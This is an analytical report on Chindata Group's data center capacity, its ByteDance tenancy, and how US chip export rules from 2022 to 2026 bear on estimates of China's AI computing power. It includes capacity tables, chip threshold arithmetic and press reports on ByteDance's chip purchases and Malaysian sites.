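# Chindata Group, US chip export controls and estimates of China's AI compute

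## Chindata's business and the US chip rules of 2022 and 2023

Chindata Group is a Chinese data center operator whose largest tenant is ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok. It builds very large sites, mostly in the region around Beijing, and rents them to a few technology companies. Its shares traded on Nasdaq from 2020 to 2023, and in those years it published each site's capacity and how much of that capacity clients were using.

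Those figures interest people who study AI because nobody outside China knows how many AI accelerators the country has. An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. A data center's power supply limits how many accelerators it can run. Since October 2022, US export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods to certain countries or companies, have limited which accelerators Chinese companies can buy. Estimating computing power from Chindata's megawatts therefore requires some knowledge of what the company rents out and which chips its tenants could lawfully install.

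### What a colocation landlord sells

Chindata sells colocation, which means it rents space, power and cooling to clients who bring their own servers. In Chindata Group's *Form 20-F* for 2022, its annual report to US regulators, the company describes its work as powering and cooling "our clients' servers and network equipment". Chindata supplies the building, transformers, backup generators, cooling plant and racks, while the client buys and installs the servers, including their chips. Chindata's engineers will monitor and maintain a client's machines on request, but they have no access to the client's data.

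Chindata's contracts run for five to ten years, and ByteDance, which brought in 86.3% of revenue in 2022, usually signs for ten. Prices depend mainly on capacity. Some contracts include electricity in the price, while under others Chindata bills the client for the power it uses, so Chindata may well know how heavily a data hall is used. It has no commercial reason to publish a count of the chips inside, and it reports ten megawatts of accelerators the same way as ten megawatts of servers storing video.

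### Megawatts, and what they measure

Chindata states its capacity in megawatts (MW) of IT power, which is the power available to the servers, excluding cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power use divided by the power its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.3, servers drawing 100 MW need 130 MW from the grid. Chindata said its average PUE was below 1.3. An analyst who mistakes a site's grid supply for its IT power will overstate the power available to its servers by a factor equal to the PUE.

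Three capacity measures recur in the company's reports:

- **Capacity in service** is IT power in finished halls that is available for clients to use. Chindata leaves its small retail sites out of it.
- **Committed capacity** is what clients have contracted for, which obliges them to pay service, rental or reservation fees. At the end of 2022 it came to 563 MW, or 92% of the 613 MW in service. Chindata lists separately any capacity with an "indication of interest", meaning that a client wants it and has negotiated substantially over a binding agreement.
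- **Utilized capacity** is the part of capacity in service that clients have moved into.

These measures can differ widely. At the end of 2022, Chindata's CN13 hall near Beijing had 13 MW in service, all of it under contract, but clients had moved into only 4 MW. An indication of interest can also be firmer than it sounds. One new Malaysian hall had no contracted capacity, yet its client was already using the full 19 MW. Utilized capacity can also exceed the power that servers draw, since a tenant can occupy space and leave machines idle or lightly loaded.

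Analysts compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the older A100 performs 312 trillion, so on that measure an A100 counts as roughly 0.32 H100-equivalents. A megawatt of data center capacity can support very different amounts of computing depending on the chip.

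### Owners since 2015

Chindata's mainland Chinese business dates from 2015. Bain Capital, a US private equity firm, set up Bridge Data Centres in 2017 to build data centres in India and Southeast Asia. Bain bought the Chinese business in April 2019 and completed its merger with Bridge on 15 July that year. The combined company took the name Chindata Group in 2020 and began trading on Nasdaq on 30 September, raising about $712 million. Bain kept more than half of the votes.

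In August 2023 Chindata signed a merger agreement for Bain to buy out the public shareholders at $8.60 per American depositary share, which valued the company at about $3.2 billion. The deal closed that December, and Chindata left Nasdaq and stopped its regular site-by-site reporting.

Bain then separated the China business from Bridge and sold the China business to HEC Technology Holding (HEC Tech), its parent Dongyangguang, and outside investors. HEC Tech is a Shanghai-listed maker of electronic components and chemical materials. According to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal*, the buyers paid CNY28 billion in cash in September 2025, which left HEC Tech with 30% and Dongyangguang with 35%.

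Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal* reports that HEC Tech announced a plan on 24 February 2026 to buy the remaining 70% of Chindata. HEC Tech published the terms on 15 June. 华尔街见闻's *东阳光：拟发行股份收购东数一号等公司股权，交易总价80.5亿元* gives the price as CNY8.05 billion in new shares and the valuation of Chindata itself as CNY29.06 billion. Seventy percent of that valuation would be over CNY20 billion, and the price is lower presumably because the holding company took on debt for the 2025 purchase.

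The plan is on hold until HEC Tech files new audited accounts. The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted the application on 20 July and sent questions nine days later, and HEC Tech published its answers in September. The accounts in the application, which ran to 28 February, expired on 30 November, so the exchange suspended its review, according to the company's notice, 东阳光's *关于发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易事项的进展公告* (2026). HEC Tech expects no major harm to the deal, which still needs the exchange's approval and registration with China's securities regulator. As of early December 2026, HEC Tech remains a 30% shareholder.

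The sale has made a little information about Chindata public again. 李 and 张 (2026), in *拟重大资产重组！千亿市值龙头加码算力赛道*, report that full ownership of Chindata's China business would have raised HEC Tech's 2025 revenue from CNY14.9 billion to CNY21.3 billion. That implies revenue of about CNY6.4 billion for the China business, compared with CNY4.55 billion for the whole group, including Bridge, in 2022. This suggests growth, though revenue is a much cruder guide than a table of sites.

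HEC Tech also has a newer computing business, HEC Cloud, with a different model. Yicai reports that the unit was set up in April 2026, buys and installs servers to a client's specification, and charges a monthly fee for each server that passes an acceptance test. A company that bills this way has to keep count of its servers, which a colocation landlord does not need to do.

### The October 2022 rule

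The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the US controls on chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created control categories 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. From 21 October 2022, anyone sending such a chip to China, or transferring it within China, needed a licence, and the Bureau said it would review most applications under a "presumption of denial". As the law firm Gibson Dunn (2022) explained, the controls also reached chips made abroad using specified US technology and software, which matters because Nvidia has its accelerators made in Taiwan.

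3A090 covered only chips that met two conditions. The chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Its data transfer rate with other chips also had to reach a threshold, which Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes per second, summed over all inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory. The A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its link to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

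Nvidia responded by slowing the link between chips. The A800 was an A100 with the link cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with the link cut from 900 to 400. Both fell outside 3A090, and Nvidia sold them lawfully in China. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so the slower link slowed training somewhat. The arithmetic inside each chip did not change, so an A800 counts the same as an A100 in an estimate of compute.

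### The October 2023 rule

A year later the Bureau closed that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October, dropped the transfer threshold and judged chips on two new quantities:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = operations per second in trillions × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres

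A data center chip falls in the stricter class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The density test prevents makers from avoiding the stricter class by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each stay under 4,800. A second class covers chips that are not in the stricter class but have a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The Bureau allowed exports of these chips under a notification procedure.

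Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below 2,400. The chip measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 2.9, below 3.2. Nvidia could therefore export the H20 to China without a licence or a notification.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Controlled under 2022 thresholds | Controlled under 2023 thresholds |
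|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

An H20 is about 0.15 H100-equivalents by raw arithmetic. It uses 400 watts at full load, compared with 700 for the H100, so a megawatt of H20s does about a quarter of the arithmetic of a megawatt of H100s. These figures somewhat understate the H20's usefulness, because it has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster. This helps a lot when a company is running a finished model for users, but less when it is training one.

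### Third countries, rented halls and rented computing

The 2022 licence requirement applied to chips going to China, so a Chinese company needed no licence under 3A090 to obtain A100s for a data center in Malaysia. The 2023 rule, in force since 17 November 2023, also requires a licence to send a controlled chip almost anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. This includes sales to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary. ByteDance's holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but on the ordinary reading the rule covers its overseas purchases because its headquarters are in Beijing.

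The test applies to whoever receives the chip, so it leaves two other arrangements largely unaffected. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese parent buys H100s, installs them in Malaysia and sells computing time to a customer in Beijing. The 2023 rule required no licence for the shipment to the Malaysian company. The customer sends in data and gets back results, which the Bureau, in advisory opinions going back to 2009, has treated as a service rather than an export of the hardware. It asked for public comment on this in 2023 and did not change its position.

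A colocation landlord rents out space but doesn't ship chips or sell computing, so it has nothing to license. It still carries some legal risk, because a general prohibition in the US regulations forbids anyone to store or service an item they know was exported illegally. A landlord that learned its tenant's servers were smuggled could violate that prohibition. The 2022 rule also restricted supplies for any "supercomputer" in China, defined as a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing, or 200 of single-precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Gibson Dunn pointed out that data center providers might have to check whether a site could reach that level. About 5,100 A100s would reach the double-precision threshold at Nvidia's peak rating, if they fitted into that space.

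### Changes since 2025

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped the number going to most countries, including Malaysia. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It also issued guidance that a provider of rented computing may need a licence if it knows that a Chinese customer will train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance did not extend this requirement to ordinary commercial customers.

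US policy on chip sales to China changed direction more than once in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, although the chip was below every published threshold. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut.

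The Bureau put this into regulation in January 2026. It kept the 2023 thresholds, so these chips still need a licence. But it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000. Sellers must also have the chips tested in the United States, and may send China no more than half the volume of a product that they sell to American customers.

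That amendment did not cover rented computing. In the same month the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau require licences for access to controlled chips over a network. Unless such a bill becomes law, a Chinese company that is barred from buying a chip for a data center abroad can in most cases still rent time on one there.

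## Company filings: capacity, use and customers

Chindata more than tripled its capacity in service in the three years to the end of 2022. It had 193 MW at the end of 2019, 291 MW at the end of 2020 and 440 MW at the end of 2021, according to Chindata Group's *Form 6-K* (2023), which the company furnished to US regulators before a bond sale. It reached 613 MW at the end of 2022 and 730 MW in June 2023, six months before it left Nasdaq.

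The company's quarterly results also show how much of those halls clients had filled. The first three rows of the table below come from the results Chindata Group (2023) published in March 2023, and the last row gives its figures for the second quarter of 2023. All figures are in megawatts.

| Date | Total, with halls under construction | In service | Committed | Utilized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 673 | 440 | 589 | 304 |
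| September 2022 | 821 | 579 | 700 | 454 |
| December 2022 | 871 | 613 | 800 | 525 |
| June 2023 | 945 | 730 | 850 | 585 |

Treating the total capacity for December 2022 as capacity in use would overstate use by two-thirds. The 800 MW of committed capacity in the table includes unfinished halls and indications of interest, while the 563 MW in the annual report covers only signed contracts for finished halls. Clients had not yet moved into 275 MW of the 800 MW.

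### Where the halls are

At the end of 2022 Chindata had 669 MW of its total capacity in what it calls the Greater Beijing Area, 37 MW in the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, 5 MW in the Greater Bay Area in the south, and 160 MW in Malaysia and India. Chindata defines the Greater Beijing Area broadly, to include campuses in Hebei and Shanxi provinces, and Shanxi alone had 308 MW. Chindata went to Shanxi for the electricity, and at Lingqiu it built its own substation in six months, large enough to support 360 MW of IT power.

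By June 2023 the Greater Beijing figure had risen to 722 MW, and Malaysia and India had 182 MW, or 19% of the total. Chindata's headline figures include this overseas capacity, so an estimate of computing inside China needs to exclude it, which leaves 763 MW.

The foreign sites made up a smaller share of the space in use. At the end of 2022, clients were using 464 MW around Beijing and only 47 MW in Malaysia and India, because much of the foreign capacity was new or unfinished. Chindata had opened two Malaysian halls in the fourth quarter, with a combined 34 MW. ByteDance filled its hall in Johor almost at once, while an international client had filled only a quarter of the hall in Kuala Lumpur by the end of the year.

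### ByteDance and the other tenants

ByteDance's share of revenue rose every year. The amounts below are in millions of yuan. The 2022 split comes from applying the 86.3% share to that year's revenue.

| Year | Total revenue | ByteDance's share | From ByteDance | From all other clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 853 | 68.2% | 582 | 271 |
| 2020 | 1,831 | 81.7% | 1,496 | 336 |
| 2021 | 2,852 | 83.2% | 2,374 | 478 |
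| 2022 | 4,552 | 86.3% | 3,928 | 624 |

Other clients' payments more than doubled, but ByteDance accounted for about 90% of the revenue growth. If every client paid the same per megawatt, ByteDance would have occupied roughly 450 of the 525 MW in use at the end of 2022. This estimate is rough because prices differ between sites and contracts.

At the end of 2022, over 90% of Chindata's contracts ran for ten years or more, according to the transcript in Refinitiv's *Q4 2022 Chindata Group Holdings Ltd Earnings Call* (2023). The average remaining term was 8.3 years, and less than 7% of contracted capacity was due to expire before the end of 2027.

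According to HEC Tech's 2025 reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, Chindata charges its main clients in China a fixed monthly price per kilowatt of capacity they have filled with servers, subject to a guaranteed minimum. Clients check the bill before paying. Chindata's figure for utilized capacity probably comes from these billing records, which would make it a fairly dependable measure of occupied space.

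Chindata's figures give a good but incomplete view of ByteDance, which also uses data centers that Chindata does not own. They are a poor sample of China's data centers as a whole. HEC Tech divides the country's data center operators into three groups: state telecom carriers such as China Telecom and China Mobile, internet companies with their own facilities such as Alibaba and Tencent, and independent companies that lease out space, such as Chindata, GDS and VNET. Chindata's growth is very weak evidence about the carriers, Alibaba or Tencent.

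Adding other data center operators is of limited help because they also depend on a few customers. Two listed competitors, Range Intelligent and Shanghai Data Port, got 91% and 98% of their 2024 revenue from their five largest customers. A total for several operators would mostly reflect the building plans of a handful of internet companies.

Chindata rarely names its smaller clients. Its results refer to "key international clients" and a "Chinese cloud client". But chief financial officer Nick Wang named Microsoft as a client on the March 2023 call. He did not say which halls Microsoft used or how much capacity it had, so it is unclear whether Microsoft is the international client in Kuala Lumpur.

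### The October 2022 rule in the figures

If the October 2022 chip rule had left ByteDance short of accelerators, the company might have moved into new data halls more slowly. Chindata's utilized capacity was 401 MW in June 2022, 454 MW in September, 525 MW in December, 537 MW in March 2023 and 585 MW in June. Clients took up 53 MW in the quarter before the rule came into force, 71 MW in the quarter when it did, 12 MW in early 2023 and 48 MW in the spring. Average growth slowed from 50 MW a quarter in the three quarters before the end of September 2022 to about 44 MW in the three quarters after.

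That is a small difference, and a simpler explanation for the weak first quarter of 2023 is that Chindata had little finished space left for clients to move into. At the end of 2022, clients had committed to about 588 MW, or 96% of the capacity in service, and had already moved into 525 MW. That left about 63 MW that clients had committed to but not yet occupied. Further growth depended on Chindata finishing new halls, and it planned to deliver 214 MW during 2023.

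The delay between ordering a hall and filling it also weakens the test. Clients order halls 15 to 24 months ahead, and Wang told investors that a finished hall takes nine months to fill on average. For example, Chindata added a 50 MW project in Shanxi in the last quarter of 2022 and planned to finish it in the third quarter of 2023. ByteDance had indicated interest in 38 MW of it by the end of 2022. At the usual pace, ByteDance would have filled its part in about mid-2024, after Chindata had stopped reporting. Most of the space that clients moved into during late 2022 and early 2023 reflected decisions made before the rule existed.

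New commitments are better evidence because they reflect what clients expect to need. Chindata received 160 MW in new commitments in 2021 and 211 MW in 2022. Of the 2022 total, 100 MW came in the last quarter, just after the export rule, and ByteDance accounted for 92 MW of that, so it evidently did not stop ordering when the rule appeared. New commitments then fell to 50 MW in the first half of 2023. That drop could reflect the rule or simply follow an unusually large quarter.

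Growth shifted somewhat toward Malaysia and India. They made up less than 5% of utilized capacity in September 2022 and 9% in December, so they must have supplied at least a third of the 71 MW added that quarter. Most of the increase in those two countries came from ByteDance's Johor hall, which Chindata had to plan and build before the 2022 rule came out. The increase is therefore weak evidence of a response to the rule, even though the rule did not stop ByteDance from sending A100s to Malaysia.

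Chindata's figures would look the same if ByteDance had filled a hall with ordinary servers while waiting for AI chips, and a longer series would not change that. The series also ends in June 2023, when ByteDance could still lawfully buy Nvidia's A800, so it cannot show any effect of the October 2023 rule that restricted those sales.

### What managers told investors

Chindata's managers spoke to investors on 15 March 2023, nearly five months after the rule took effect. According to the transcript, neither they nor the analysts from Morgan Stanley, CICC and Jefferies mentioned export controls.

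Discussing ChatGPT, chief executive Wu Huapeng said through an interpreter that AI would increase demand for computing power in the long term and that Chindata's existing clients were among the pioneers. He also said Chindata had long experience with high-density racks for GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells as accelerators. His remarks are some evidence that Chindata's data halls already contained AI hardware, but he was promoting the company and gave no quantity.

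Wang was more careful, saying the extra demand was hard to quantify. The company forecast 120 to 150 MW of new business a year, about 30% of it outside China. Wang called this a baseline that excluded any surge from ChatGPT. The forecast was well below the 211 MW of commitments Chindata had won in 2022. When the Jefferies analyst suggested that the company's 2023 financial targets also looked low, Wang replied that they were based on existing contracts and the usual time to fill a data hall, again without mentioning chip supply.

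HEC Tech's June 2026 acquisition report describes risks to Chindata's business from policy changes, competition, debt, new technology and dependence on a few clients. It does not list tenants' access to chips as a risk.

The lack of any warning from Chindata is weak evidence that ByteDance had the chips it wanted. A tenant that cannot get accelerators still owes Chindata the guaranteed minimum and can fill the hall with other servers, so a long shortage would hurt Chindata mainly by reducing new orders.

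### Checking "utilized" against electricity use

Chindata's electricity use gives a rough idea of how much of its utilized capacity the servers were drawing. The company used 3.03 billion kilowatt-hours in 2022. A year has 8,760 hours, so its average draw was

3,030,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 346 MW.

This includes cooling and other overheads, which a PUE figure can remove. HEC Tech gives a PUE of 1.21 for the Chinese sites in 2024. Applying that to 2022 gives

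346 MW ÷ 1.21 ≈ 286 MW of average IT load.

Utilized capacity grew from 304 MW to 525 MW over the year. It averaged about 405 MW, assuming steady growth between the dates Chindata reported. Servers were therefore drawing around 70% of the power available in the space clients had moved into.

The PUE is the least certain input because it covers only the Chinese sites and comes from a later year. At 1.3, Chindata's upper limit for 2022, the IT load would be 266 MW, or 66% of utilized capacity. Omitting the foreign sites matters less because they were still small. If 5% of the load had run at a PUE of 1.5, the estimated IT load would fall only from 286 MW to about 282 MW.

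A draw of 70% is unsurprising. Clients reserve enough power for their servers' peaks, and servers seldom all peak together. Some machines may also have been idle or waiting for installation. The electricity figure does not distinguish between these causes. Assuming that all utilized capacity ran at full power would make an estimate of electricity use, or of computing actually done, about 40% too high.

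### Disclosures since the sale to HEC Tech

HEC Tech and its partners completed their purchase of Chindata's China business in January 2026. Their documents give less detail than Chindata's earlier quarterly results, but they cover later years and leave out Bridge's sites in Malaysia and India.

At the end of May 2025, the China business had 782 MW in operation and 137 MW under construction, for a total of 919 MW. In June 2023, Chindata had 763 MW built or under construction in China. The two totals may not be exactly comparable, because HEC Tech's count of data centers includes retail sites, which Chindata used to exclude from its capacity in service.

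HEC Tech's valuation also assumed 1,017 MW of future projects, bringing the total to about 1,937 MW by 2034. Chindata has a further agreement with the city of Zhongwei in Ningxia, in China's northwest, for three campuses that could eventually reach 1.2 GW, and the valuation includes only part of that capacity. These projects are plans, and even for the 137 MW under construction in May 2025, Chindata had signed or won contracts for only 44 MW.

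ByteDance still appears to account for most of Chindata's revenue. According to the June 2026 report, "Customer A" contributed 91.0% of revenue in 2024 and 90.1% in 2025. HEC Tech does not name the largest client in either document, but Yicai lists ByteDance among Chindata's clients, and no other company seems likely to be so large a customer.

The 2025 reply seems inconsistent with the later figure, since it shows the largest client paying CNY4.85 billion of the CNY6.05 billion earned in 2024, or about 80%. HEC Tech most likely combined two related clients later. Adding the second-largest client's CNY641 million brings the 2024 share to 90.8%, and the same sum for January to May 2025 gives 90.4%, both very close to the later figure. If HEC Tech did combine the two clients, Chindata's dependence on ByteDance in China has probably not eased since 2022.

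Revenue growth has slowed sharply. Chindata's total revenue grew 56% in 2021 and 60% in 2022, but revenue from the China business grew only about 5% in 2025, from CNY6.05 billion to CNY6.37 billion. In the first two months of 2026, the China business had revenue of about CNY1.07 billion, almost exactly the same monthly rate as in 2025.

Revenue also gives a rough estimate of how full the halls are. In 2022 the group earned about CNY11.2 million for each megawatt in use. At that rate, revenue of CNY6.37 billion would correspond to about 570 MW in use, well below the 782 MW in operation. HEC Tech says that Chindata's halls have usually been more than 90% full within three to ten months of opening, which would suggest more than 700 MW in use. The estimates may differ because some of the newest halls were still filling or because Chindata now earns less per megawatt. Bridge's different prices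 also affect the 2022 rate.

Chindata's revenue is a poor measure of how much AI its main tenant, ByteDance, runs. HEC Tech cites public figures showing that ByteDance's AI model, Doubao, processed over 4 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day in December 2024 and over 12 trillion in March 2025. Yet the two clients that HEC Tech seems to have combined paid only about 3% more per month in early 2025 than in 2024. ByteDance could have met the extra demand with newer chips in the same halls, more efficient software or data centers elsewhere, and Chindata's accounts would look much the same in each case.

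## Reports on tenants' chips in China and at Bridge sites in Malaysia

Neither Chindata nor Bridge Data Centres publishes a list of the chips in its halls, so outsiders rely on press reports, many citing unnamed sources, and on a few statements by companies and governments. Most give the size of an order or a budget, but few confirm that the chips arrived or name the building. The reports on China therefore describe ByteDance's supply as a whole, and the share in Chindata's halls is unknown.

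### ByteDance's Nvidia chips

LatePost, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in June 2023 that ByteDance had ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia accelerators that year. It put the company's combined total of A100s and H800s, delivered or on order, at 100,000. That total would equal between about 32,000 H100s, if all the chips were A100s, and 100,000, if all were H800s.

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had ordered about 70,000 A800s, worth around $700 million, for delivery in 2024. The October 2023 rule took effect before then, so ByteDance probably never received most of them in China. An estimate that counts the order as installed chips may be too high by up to 22,000 H100-equivalents.

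Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that ByteDance ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s. If all were H20s, they would equal about 34,000 H100s in computing power. ByteDance could therefore have bought more than twice as many chips as LatePost counted without getting more computing power. But if a tenth of the chips were H100s for use abroad and the rest H20s, the total would rise to about 54,000 H100-equivalents.

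The public figures for later years are budgets. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that put ByteDance's Nvidia budget for 2026 at about $14 billion, up from about $12 billion in 2025. The 2026 plan depended on Nvidia being allowed to sell the chips in China, so it doesn't reliably indicate what ByteDance received.

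Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips depends on Beijing's permission as well as Washington's. Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that the Chinese government has signalled that it may let some companies buy a new Nvidia chip made for high-end professional computers. This suggests that Nvidia's stronger chips are still scarce in China, because companies with plenty of data center chips would have little reason to want the new one.

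### Chinese chips and supply in late 2026

ByteDance's main Chinese chip suppliers are Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer. According to ServerNews' *ByteDance ведёт переговоры о покупке китайских ИИ-ускорителей Iluvatar CoreX и Baidu* (2026), Reuters reported in June 2026 that ByteDance was also in talks with Baidu and with Iluvatar CoreX of Shanghai, which would become its third large domestic supplier. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, puts the planned purchase from Iluvatar at 50,000 chips or more. These chips are for inference (running trained models), so they would add little training capacity.

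ByteDance is also designing its own accelerator. The US chip designer Qualcomm is helping it secure manufacturing capacity, according to *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reports that Chinese companies are also competing for scarce packaging substrates, the small layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a server. ByteDance is reportedly preparing to spend CNY100 billion a year on them by 2030, and Huawei's chip unit is among its competitors for them.

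The United States added to the pressure in November 2026 by tightening its rules on data centers abroad. Reuters then reported that ByteDance was moving part of its planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to its own processors and to chips from Huawei and Cambricon. The companies had not settled the amounts, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). Reuters' sources doubted that Chinese chipmakers could meet the demand. The News International's *China's tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026) adds that having Samsung or TSMC make the chips abroad could bring tougher US controls.

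Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term goal of 20 GW of data center capacity. He linked chip supply to demand for data center space, which Chindata's managers did not do for investors in March 2023. ByteDance may decide differently from Alibaba, however.

A hall that ByteDance occupies in China today could contain Nvidia chips from several generations, Chinese accelerators, ordinary servers or a mixture. None of these reports gives the proportions.

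### Bridge's campuses in Malaysia

Bridge began its largest early project in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, while Singapore was not allowing new data centers. Laforga (2021) reported in *Chindata's Bridge Data Centres Breaks Ground on 100MW Malaysian Campus* on 1 December 2021 that construction was under way. The campus, called MY06, would have three buildings and nearly triple Bridge's capacity. Chindata had already promised at least 80 MW of it to an unnamed anchor client.

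That client was ByteDance. *Bridge Data Centres And Bytedance Celebrate Grand Opening* (2022), a release from the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), lists ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary as the anchor tenant. Bridge broke ground in November 2021 and opened the first building on 20 October 2022. The release puts the whole campus's planned size at 110 MW. The United States released its chip rule on 7 October, and the licence requirement for chips took effect on 21 October, the day after the opening.

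MY06 therefore cannot have been a response to the rule. Even the first US restriction on sending A100s to China, a letter to Nvidia in August 2022, came nine months after work began. These dates bear only on why Bridge built the campus. ByteDance could still change its plans for what to install there, and until November 2023 it could lawfully buy A100s and H100s for Malaysia.

Bridge has since planned much larger sites. In June 2024 it announced a 100 MW facility south of Kuala Lumpur. That December it signed an agreement with the state power company for 400 MW to supply MY07, another Johor campus, according to *Bain-Backed Bridge Data Centres Signs 400MW Power Deal for New Malaysia Facility* (Caillavet, 2024). If the 400 MW also has to run the cooling, a PUE of 1.3 would leave about 308 MW for servers. MY07 was still under construction, and Caillavet names no tenant, so the agreement is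 not evidence of ByteDance's computing.

Bridge Data Centres depends on borrowing for its expansion and has announced a US$2.8 billion bank loan for campuses in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere. Its owner, Bain Capital, has been looking for a buyer for a stake. Reuters reported in April 2026 that the process valued Bridge at $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Bain Capital seeks buyer for stake in Bridge Data Centres*.

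### ByteDance's $2.5 billion chip deal

In March 2026 news outlets reported that ByteDance would use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. TechRepublic, citing Tom's Hardware, describes 500 systems of 72 chips each, worth more than $2.5 billion. Aolani, a Malaysian cloud company, operates the systems and appears to own the chips, and ByteDance pays for access. Aolani's hardware had previously been worth about $100 million.

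A B200 equals about 2.3 H100s on the 16-bit measure, so the cluster would equal roughly 82,000 H100s. Each 72-chip system draws around 120 kW, so all 500 would draw about 60 MW. At the end of 2022, clients were using only 47 MW across all of Bridge's sites in Malaysia and India.

TechRepublic does not name the data center. Bridge is one of many operators in Malaysia, and ByteDance's lease at MY06 is not evidence that Aolani's machines are there. Including the cluster in an estimate of Bridge's computing capacity would therefore be a guess.

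Nvidia said it had no objection and that the deal complied with the export controls then in force, which generally allowed such rentals.

### Why ByteDance's computing in Malaysia grew

At the opening of MY06, Teresa Tan, ByteDance's public policy director for Southeast Asia, described it as a way to provide online services "to people across the globe" with privacy and security protections. According to The Next Web, however, ByteDance and other Chinese companies used Malaysian data centers because they wanted Nvidia chips that US controls kept out of China.

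The dates help to separate these explanations, because the advantage of being in Malaysia changed with the rules.

| Date | Event | How ByteDance could get Nvidia's best chips |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Bridge breaks ground at MY06 | Buy them for China or Malaysia |
| October 2022 | First MY06 building opens | Buy them for Malaysia, but not for China without a licence |
| June 2024 | Malaysia announces ByteDance's AI investment proposal | Rent them in Malaysia, or buy them for either country under licence |
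| December 2024 | Bridge signs the MY07 power agreement | As in June 2024 |
| March 2026 | Outlets report the Aolani deal | As in June 2024 |

Serving users abroad is the better explanation for MY06. When Bridge started building, ByteDance could install the same chips in Beijing. In the year after the first rule, it still had only a modest reason to move AI work abroad, because it could buy A800s and H800s for China.

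That changed in late 2023, when the best Nvidia chip ByteDance could buy for China without a licence became the much weaker H20. In June 2024 Malaysia's trade minister announced that ByteDance proposed to invest MYR10 billion, about $2.1 billion, to make the country a regional AI hub. Mingtiandi reports that ByteDance planned to spend another MYR1.5 billion on expanding its data centers. Access to chips is a much more plausible motive for these plans than for MY06.

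Even then, it may not be the whole explanation. ByteDance's foreign users wanted AI features too, and Malaysia also attracted companies that had no trouble buying Nvidia chips, such as Google, which was investing $2 billion in its first data center and cloud region there. The Aolani deal is stronger evidence, because it gave ByteDance 36,000 chips of a kind it could not install in China without a licence. It is unclear how much of that computing was meant for training models and how much for serving users abroad.

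ByteDance probably came to Johor to serve users, while access to chips probably explains a good part of its AI expansion in Malaysia since 2024. MY07's tenants are not yet public, so the site isn't evidence for either explanation.

### Megaspeed at a Bridge site

The best public evidence of AI accelerators in a Bridge hall concerns a different tenant, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing on Nvidia chips. Nvidia inspected Bridge's facilities in autumn 2025 and saw vast quantities of servers containing its chips, according to *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Free Malaysia Today. Bridge's was by far Megaspeed's largest site. Bloomberg gives no count, but an inspection by the chips' maker is much firmer evidence than an order or a budget.

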